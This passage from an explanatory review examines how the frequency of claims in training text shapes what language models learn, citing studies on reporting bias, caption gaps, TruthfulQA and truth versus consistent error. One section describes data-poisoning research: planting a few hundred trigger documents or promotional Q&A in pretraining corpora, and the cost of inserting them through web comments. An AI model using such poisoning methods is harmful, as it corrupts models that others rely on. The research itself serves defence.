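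Kauf and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation but did not test it by counting such events in a corpus. Grammar may also help, because the subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation. A model can therefore learn from any sentence about shopping that laptops don't buy things. No comparable pattern rules out a boy as a tutor.

The high score on impossible events is fragile. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 models that had only been pretrained, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. It compared odd but possible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible ones whose last word suited the topic, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half of the time. In a family of ten models from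 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none rose above chance at any point in training, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse.

Reporting bias can't be the cause here, because nobody writes about brakes issuing parking tickets. The models were responding to the association between brakes and cars. The probability a model assigns to a sentence is therefore a poor guide to what it treats as possible, so the 78% in the earlier study may understate what those models had learned about which events are likely.

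Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for that knowledge inside the models instead. They sorted events into four categories: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. Their training sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025) and were about equally rare in text across all four categories, so a model could not tell the categories apart just by how often people write about such events.

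The researchers started with pairs of sentences that differ in category, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the final full stop of each sentence. They then subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the probable one's and averaged the differences over many pairs, which gave a direction running from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

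In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as comparing sentence probabilities, and sometimes much better. It also worked on deliberately misleading pairs, including sentences from the same collection that Michaelov and colleagues used. During training, the models first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. So a model can represent differences between kinds of events that its word predictions don't clearly reflect, although the evidence that it uses these directions when it writes is preliminary.

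### What caption writers leave out

A text-only model can learn about colours and events from other sentences if the most common ones mislead it. Models that learn from pictures and captions may have no other source. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* examined four kinds of information that people tend to leave out of captions: where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. People seldom have a reason to write "a cat left of a dog" instead of "a cat and a dog", or to add that the photo contains no parrots.

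The researchers searched collections of captions and other training text for words such as "left of", "three", "not" and "before". They checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, because the "under" in "jeans under $25", for example, doesn't describe position. The table gives the estimated percentage of entries in which the word described the picture.

| Training text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
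|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo (detailed captions plus academic datasets) | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

They adapted four existing tests to see whether models had learned the matching skills. One showed two household objects and asked whether one was on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. Another asked models to count between 2 and 10 objects. The negation test offered four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which was true. The time test asked whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. People got nearly every question right. The scores below are percentages.

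| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (learned from LAION) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

OpenCLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, it would tend to rate "a car that is not red" as a good match.

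To see whether scale would help, the researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captions. More compute did not improve scores on position or time, and it improved negation very little. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores for everything except negation, which stayed below chance. Speakers of other languages presumably leave out the same things.

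The paper's title goes further than this evidence, which shows only that more captions of the same kind did not help one family of models. According to the paper, such trends can break at larger scales. Qwen2-VL has only 7 billion parameters but got nearly every question about position right. Better training data is the obvious explanation, but neither Qwen2-VL's makers nor OpenAI published enough detail to confirm it. All the models in the table are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

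One reason scale would fix the colour of bananas but not "before" is that a colour looks much the same wherever it appears. A model that has learned "black" from shoes and horses can recognise it on almost anything, and "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions. "Before" has no appearance of its own, since the scene before a football match looks nothing like the scene before an exam.

The tasks also require different kinds of learning. The usual colour of a banana is a single fact, which a text model can get right if its corpus states or implies it often enough. No corpus contains the number of cats in a new photograph, so the model has to learn to count, and it can learn this only from captions that give the number. Writers mention colours in misleading proportions, whereas they often leave numbers out of captions. The comparison is loose because the colour results came from models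 that had never seen a picture. But it fits the finding that scale helped most with counting, which caption writers mention more often than the other three.

One possible remedy is to ask people to mention what they usually leave out. The researchers paid workers to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions and counted the captions that contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
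|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's, which request none of the four | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's, which request position and number | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo's (Molmo's captions), which request position and number | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New ones, which request all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People mostly added what the instructions requested and little else. When the researchers instead kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words, workers mentioned position and number about twice as often but never used negation or described what came before or after. The experiment also supports reporting bias as the cause of the gaps in the original captions, because asking for these things would not have helped much if they were simply hard to put into words.

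It is less certain whether such captions would produce a better model. The researchers could not afford to pretrain one, and they did not train on the captions they had collected. Instead, they mixed existing counting questions with LLaVA's ordinary training data until 39% of the examples involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Finetuning LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 of these examples raised its counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7%, so the extra counting examples account for a small gain of 3.7 points on one of the four skills.

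Having a model write the captions is cheaper, but it can bring the problem back. GPT-4 was told to mention counts and positions when it wrote much of LLaVA's training data, but it got many of them wrong, for example by writing "left of" for something on the right.

### Asking models for real frequencies

Knowing that bananas are usually yellow is easier than knowing what proportion of people have diabetes. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know such proportions, using 169 tasks based on ten sets of US statistics, including the census, health surveys and arrest records. Each task was about how often something is true of people of a given age, sex, income or other characteristic.

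The score for a task depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error from knowing nothing)

Suppose 25% of people in some group have tried marijuana. A blind guess of 50% is off by 25 points and scores 0. An answer of 35% is off by 10 points and scores 60. Negative scores count as 0.

The researchers asked models for estimates in two ways. First, they asked a yes-or-no question about a single person, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and took the model's probability for "yes" as its estimate. Second, they asked for the probability directly. On tasks that involved one characteristic, such as age, the best openly available models averaged 22 out of 100 with the first method and 41 with the second. On tasks that combined two to five characteristics, they averaged 17 and 33.

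The first method probably understates what the models have learned. If a quarter of a group has tried marijuana, "no" is the best guess about any one member, but a model that confidently gives that answer will appear to estimate the group's rate at near zero. The second method is fairer, and the models still score low on it.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder tasks. But both scored below 46, which is what a formula would have scored by giving the true national average for everyone, regardless of age or weight. This is a demanding comparison, because the models weren't given the true average. GPT-4.1 scored 0 on 11 of the tasks, and still scored 0 on all 11 when the researchers let it search the web. Both models are from early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

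These errors don't necessarily come from reporting bias. The benchmark measures how large a model's errors are, but not whether the model overestimates the things people like to write about. A model might underestimate how common diabetes is because newspapers rarely cover it, or because it never learned how the rate changes with age and weight. To distinguish these explanations, a test would need to compare each error with how often text mentions the thing in question, as CoDa did for colours.

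## Does repetition make a model believe a claim?

Researchers have studied the effect of repetition by counting the documents in a corpus that link a subject to an answer, such as a poet to a birthplace, then checking whether a model trained on that corpus gives the answer. Models are more likely to give an answer that their corpus repeats. They have also stated popular misconceptions, although later training corrects many of these.

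### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the documents in several large corpora that mentioned both the subject (Dante) and the answer (Florence). They used software to identify the people, places and things each document mentioned. The count is rough, because a document can mention both without answering the question. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

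The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Mentions of the two together matter most. When the two rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them did not predict accuracy. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that the number of passages mentioning both predicts a model's performance better than the subject's popularity on Wikipedia does.

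Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers tested whether removing documents would lower accuracy. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that linked the subject to the answer, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining 70% of the corpus. It did much worse than a model trained on the whole corpus on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few. The model trained on the smaller corpus also had less training, but this made it only slightly worse overall.

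Training on more text of the same kind would probably not help models much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others. Similarly, hundreds of American news sources neglect the same causes of death. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that pretraining on more data did not significantly improve a model's ability to acquire and keep facts.

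### When a more common pairing wins

A subject may appear more often with a wrong answer than with the right one in a model's training text. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and some smaller models on sentences such as "Bell Labs is owned by". The models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus in which Bell Labs appears with Nokia, its owner, in 1,744 documents and with Google in 5,167. GPT-J completed the sentence with "Google". It also gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19).

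Few of those 5,167 documents are likely to state that Google owns Bell Labs. Most of them probably mention both companies for some other reason, so a model can output a false claim that rarely appears in its corpus.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats corpus frequency as a prior, meaning a starting preference that the wording of the question has to overcome. For Bell Labs, we could write this as:

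odds of Google over Nokia = (5,167 ÷ 1,744) × how much better the question fits Google than Nokia

The first factor is about 3, so the words "is owned by" would have to favour Nokia by more than 3 to 1 for the model to give the right answer. For Tim Mitchell, "was born in" would have to favour Detroit by more than 13 to 1. A model that is better at recognising statements about ownership or birth can overcome a larger imbalance. These figures are only illustrative, because a model's starting preferences may not match the document counts.

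In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did, so in most errors the wrong answer was not the more common one. The share rose to 95% when the right answer appeared in fewer than one in 64 of the subject's documents. This is partly because almost any wrong guess will be more common than an answer that hardly appears. But the wrong answers in this group appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, so GPT-J was probably not guessing at random.

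Relying on frequency often works. When Kang and Choi restricted the choices to plausible answers for each type of question, a program that picked the answer appearing in the most documents with the subject got about 60% right, the same as GPT-J. They found the same link between frequency and accuracy in GPT-4, which was more accurate overall, but they had to use counts from the Pile because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training data.

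Under the working definition of belief, a model must use a claim in reasoning as well as give the right answer. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models finetuned on plain statements of new facts tended to learn which words go together. These associations let them answer simple questions, but not solve problems that required reasoning with the facts. Models learned the facts better from text that only implied them, because they could not predict that text from word associations alone. The study did not test whether the same is true of pretraining.

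### Accepting a conclusion because it is familiar

Familiar claims can also distort a model's reasoning. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a premise and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Separately, they asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and used the answer to judge whether the claim was familiar from training. They call a tendency to accept familiar conclusions whatever the premise "attestation bias".

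A model that accepts the conclusion about Bush may have reasoned from the premise or just recognised the conclusion. To test which, the researchers kept the conclusion and replaced the premise with a randomly chosen one about the same person and place, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". Living in Texas does not make someone a politician, so a model that reasons from the premise should now reject the conclusion.

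With a random premise, LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly answer that the premise supported the conclusion when the conclusion was familiar as when it was not. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. About 10% of the random premises happened to support their conclusions, but there is no obvious reason this would happen more often with familiar conclusions.

Another experiment changed the names in an inference but kept its logic. "India exports tons of rice" implies that India exports rice, just as "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" implies that Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the valid inferences with the original names, but only 67% with names rare in the news and 55% with names common there. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference. LLaMA and PaLM showed the bias after pretraining alone, so it does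 not depend on finetuning.

These models are old, and the researchers judged familiarity from the models' own answers instead of searching their training data. The results show that the models favoured conclusions they already took to be true, but not how many repetitions produce that effect.

### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat false claims that people make. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them. A larger model is better at predicting text, so it should also be better at reproducing popular mistakes. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a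 mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were true, informative, or both, according to human judges.

| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
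| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |

A person who took the test gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers rose to 58% when its prompt told it to avoid common myths and to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain. With that prompt, only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

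The larger models gave more false answers, but the largest model in each family also gave a higher share of answers that were both true and informative than the smallest did. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" and irrelevant or empty statements as true, so small models scored well partly by saying very little. Vagueness can't fully explain their higher scores, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where no model could avoid the question.

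A more serious objection is that the way the researchers chose the questions put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage. They tested their early questions on that model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. This filtering could make it score lower than other models even if it were no less truthful.

The other 380 questions provide a fairer test, because the researchers wrote them without trying them on the model. On these questions, the average truth score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.28 for the largest. The decline was less regular than on the full set, since the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.26. Scores also fell with size in the GPT-Neo/J models, from 0.38 to 0.29, although the researchers had not selected any questions against them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) notes that the pattern also appears in GPT-2 and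 T5 models. The 380 questions are still not entirely independent of GPT-3, because the researchers had already learned what kinds of question it got wrong.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the form of the questions was causing the wrong answers. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The largest GPT-3 model answered "flying" when asked what broomsticks can be used for, but correctly answered that mops are for cleaning floors. Larger models did better on these altered questions, and rewording the original questions made little difference to the models' scores.

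Imitation seems the best explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not count how often the training text repeats each falsehood, or compare models trained on different numbers of repetitions. Some answers may also reflect confusion about context. A model that says a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds is repeating something many people sincerely believe, but one that says broomsticks can fly may be continuing a fairy tale.

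### Why newer models do better

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They named imitation of undesirable patterns in training data as one of four likely causes. On several winning tasks, performance declined with size up to a point and then improved in still larger models. TruthfulQA scores have also recovered, and the three main possible explanations are post-training (the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant), scale and contamination.

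The evidence is strongest for post-training. Lin and colleagues report an early comparison of two versions of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had trained one version to behave as though it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Among the largest models, this version improved with size on the multiple-choice test, while the version without that training got worse. *WebGPT* (2021) describes GPT-3 models finetuned to answer questions using a web browser. The larger of these models also gave true and informative answers more often, but this is less clear evidence for post-training because the models could look up the answers.

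In January 2025, Lin and Evans, with James Chua, reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that even models without post-training now seem to do better on the benchmark as they get larger. But those models still do substantially worse than chat models that are equally good at general knowledge and mathematics. The researchers tested a new version of the benchmark that offers one true and one false answer to each question, and estimated that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. They were less sure that scale alone helps when a model has to write its own answer.

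Written answers have improved too. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that a post-trained model scored 61.1% on all 817 questions, compared with 18% to 21% for the largest GPT-3 model in 2021. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because different judges can mark the same answer differently.

Contamination means that a model has seen the test in training, which is quite possible for TruthfulQA, a benchmark public since 2021. The 2026 study found that a method for improving truthfulness appeared to gain 7.5 points when its training data included TruthfulQA questions, but only 1.0 when it didn't. In another comparison in the study, training on these questions slightly lowered the score. These results concern methods added to a finished model, so they can't show how much of the improvement since 2021 comes from benchmark questions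 in the pretraining data.

Models can also do well on the multiple-choice versions without knowing the answers. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions. The two-choice version was a response to this, but it has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a program that picks out true answers 68.9% of the time using only features such as an answer's length, hedging and negations. For example, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

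That program would outscore 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. An earlier version of the leaderboard, LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA*, ranked Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-instruct first, with 77.5%. That model is far from the strongest available, which suggests that leading developers no longer report their scores on this test.

There is little sign that models have relied heavily on these shortcuts. Nearly all the models that Lin, Chua and Evans tested did better with two choices than with the old version, even though the old version's extra wrong answers should have made the true one easier to spot. *Judging by the Cover* removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, leaving 476 of 790. The program's accuracy then fell to near chance, but the ranking of 14 models stayed much the same.

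None of these studies measures how much each factor contributed to the improvement. Post-training probably accounts for much of it and scale for some, but the contribution of contamination is unknown.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers can measure how much text it takes to change a model by planting documents in its training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but with 100 they did not.

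Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect was about the same despite this more than twentyfold drop in share, so it depended on the number of documents rather than their share. Earlier work had expressed the requirement as a share. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that 0.001% was enough for a similar attack to survive later training, which for a large corpus would be far more than 250 documents.

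However, nothing else in the corpus showed what should follow the trigger phrase. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a claim about the world. They planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They used new questions to measure how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the promoted company. Without planted text, the figure was between 52% and 55%.

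Graf and colleagues set the planted text at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the corpus and did not vary its amount separately. But they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more planted text at the same share. We can therefore calculate the amounts and compare models that saw similar amounts at different shares. The shifts below are in percentage points.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model, share | Shift | Larger model, share | Shift |
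|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 |

In each row, planted text makes up a tenth of the share in the larger model's corpus that it does in the smaller model's, yet the shifts are similar in three of the four rows. When the share stays at 0.001%, the shift grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which saw 20 times as much planted text. The amount of planted text seems to predict the shift better than its share does. This is only suggestive, because the models also differ in size, and the shifts level off at about 20 points, which could hide differences in the lower rows.

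Finetuning the models to follow instructions removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest share, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The finetuning data contained none of the planted text. The test can't show whether finetuning erased the preference or just kept it from affecting answers in a chat format.

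Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily someone could plant such text through comments on web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for selecting training data. Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents into a corpus would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate comes from simulated comments and one set of filters, and other developers' filters may let through more or less.

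These experiments did not test claims that the rest of the corpus clearly contradicts. The models started with almost no preference between Citroen and Renault, so the planted text had little to overcome. If a few hundred pages said that the Sun goes round the Earth, far more pages in the corpus would say the opposite. The share of pages making the claim should matter more in that case, because a model lowers its loss by matching how often each version appears in similar contexts.

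## If truth and error are equally common, which wins?

A large corpus often contains both a claim and its contradiction. If models matched the frequencies in their training text, they would give a true answer as often as an equally common false one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics that was wrong half the time. Correct answers had a modest advantage over scattered mistakes, but in most tests they had none over mistakes that followed one consistent rule.

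### Two solutions to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marks which is correct.

In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. The correct answer to "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might contain a mistake in the last step and give 2x + 11. The next problem would contain a different mistake. In the second version, the errors are coherent, meaning all the wrong solutions to one type of problem follow the same false rule. For example, if the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, where the number outside the brackets multiplies only the first term inside, the wrong answer to the same problem would be 2x + 5.

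Right and wrong solutions are equally common, use the same format and have no named author. If a model still prefers the right ones, something in the solutions themselves must explain the preference.

### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers the truth by giving it the right answer and one wrong answer, then counting how often it assigns the right one a higher probability. Krestnikov calls this pair accuracy, but a model can score well on it without preferring the truth.

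Suppose an error could take ten forms, and the model can't predict which one will appear. If it only copies frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of the ten errors a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single error, but only as likely as all the errors combined.

Krestnikov's remedy is to count all the errors together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N))

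In the example, the share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. A model that copies frequencies scores 50% however many forms the error can take, so a score above 50% shows a real preference for the correct answer. The formula requires a complete list of possible errors, which Krestnikov could make because a program had generated the errors. Each problem had 12 possible errors on average.

The table gives the results as percentages. The second and third columns compare the correct answer to each problem with the one random error that the corpus contains for it.

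| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share against one random error | Share against all random errors | Share against the coherent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answers, nine points above their 50% frequency. Measured by pair accuracy, the advantage is 37 points, about four times as large.

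The three smaller models show no preference for the truth, but their low scores don't mean they preferred errors. Krestnikov also trained models on a similar corpus without any errors, where the share should be 100%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%, but the 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1%. The smallest model spread a third of its probability over wrong answers it had never seen, presumably because it was bad at mathematics.

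The model size at which the preference appears also depends on the test. In a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a wrong solution to each problem, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million. On problems outside the training text, it was clear only in models of a newer design with at least 418 million parameters, which scored 54% to 57%.

Coherent errors did about as well as correct solutions at every model size. The scores slightly below 50% occurred because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. When Krestnikov used only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also scored within one percentage point of 50%.

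### When errors outnumber the truth

When the error is coherent, the model tends to prefer whichever version is more common. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one possible false answer.

Random errors need a much larger majority to win. Krestnikov gave the 86-million-parameter model four different random errors for every correct solution. If the model had copied these frequencies, the correct answer's share would have been 20%. Its share was 36.1%, and about eight possible errors split the rest.

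A model can answer correctly even when it puts most of the probability on errors, because the correct answer can still be the most likely single answer. On 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for those trained with coherent errors. Some of this gap may come from random errors splitting the probability among many wrong answers, rather than from any preference for the truth, but a user would get more correct answers either way.

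People who misremember where a poet was born will name many different towns, but people who share a popular misconception give the same wrong answer, such as that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. This may partly explain why early models did so badly on TruthfulQA, whose questions target mistakes that many people share.

### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov's original explanation was that models favour whatever compresses best. A program can use a model's predictions to store text in a smaller file, with about −log₂ p bits for each token to which the model gave probability p. The training loss adds up the same quantities, so lowering the loss also shrinks the file.

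Correct mathematics compresses well because a few rules cover any number of problems, whereas a model has to memorise each random error separately. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one, so it should do equally well, and in the main experiments it did. The hypothesis also predicts that more complicated false systems lose more heavily. Krestnikov tested this in two experiments but has since withdrawn both as evidence for it.

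The first experiment used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The smallest model's pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten, but the correct answer's share did not rise. It was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. Pair accuracy rose because the extra rules divided the same probability among more errors, so the increase is weaker support than it first seemed.

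In the second experiment, a single false rule added an amount from a fixed table to the first multiplication in each problem. The table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries, so a model had to store more numbers to learn a longer table. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% with one entry to 71.8% with 64 when measured against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every error the table could have produced. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over the entries, so each error looks unlikely on its own.

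This experiment also produced an exception to the main result, in which a false rule lost to the truth even though it was simple and consistent. With one entry, the rule always adds the same amount, yet the correct answer got 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. Each problem had only one false answer, and the solutions were equally long, so neither of the usual distortions applies. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, so the reason may be that the corpus contained more examples of correct multiplication than of false.

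### Can the model predict the error?

A model may discount errors it can't predict, which is the one part of the compression hypothesis that survives. Krestnikov tested this by varying what determined the wrong answer to each problem in the corpus. In the easiest condition, the wrong answer depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern a model could learn. In harder conditions, it depended on two or three digits, on all the numbers together, or on chance. The table shows the correct answer's share on new problems for a model with 474 million parameters. Every row uses the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem.

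| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| By chance | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers (no model learned this) | 54.8% |
| From three digits | 48.8% |
| From two digits | 49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between chance and one digit.

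The correct answer still won by about 65% to 35% when compared only with the wrong answer that fits the pattern, so the 43.4% doesn't show that a learnable false system beats the truth. Combining the two results gives a very rough split of 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the wrong answer that fits the pattern, and 33% for wrong answers that don't. The model had therefore learned the pattern only partly. Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether it had moved towards the false system or was just less sure of its arithmetic.

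### From mathematics to organised misconceptions

Krestnikov also ran the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. One version of the corpus replaced names at random with others of the same kind. Another replaced each name consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and consistently altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the false version.

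With random replacements, models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs, but we can't conclude from this that truth beats equally common error. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allows so many false versions that a model copying frequencies would prefer the original in nearly every pair. The share formula doesn't help either, because even paragraphs with one name had about 2,800 possible errors, and a model trained only on unaltered text gave the correct version just 5.6% of the probability.

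The result for consistent replacements is a weak test of how models treat real misconceptions. If a corpus replaces every name using the same mapping, the false text has almost the same structure as the true text, with different labels. Text alone then gives a model very little evidence about which labels are correct.

Most real misconceptions appear alongside other facts. A corpus in which some people write that the Earth is flat also contains flight times, time zones and descriptions of lunar eclipses. One of Krestnikov's smaller experiments suggests that such connections help models favor the truth. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a coherent error against another area of mathematics, pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the largest. Krestnikov did not calculate shares for this experiment, so we don't know how much of the rise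 is real.

If the rise is real, the misconceptions most likely to survive training are those that people repeat in the same form and that little else in the corpus contradicts. A made-up quotation from a politician is a good example, since nothing else depends on whether the politician said it. The results also suggest that coordination helps a disinformation campaign. If a hundred accounts all gave the same false cause for a plane crash, that claim would compete only with the truth, and not with ninety-nine other false causes. Krestnikov warns that coordinated errors could also evade filters that rely on errors varying.

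These are extrapolations from very small models and mostly from mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The experiments also removed clues that real text provides, such as who wrote a statement and where it appeared.

### Models trained only on old text

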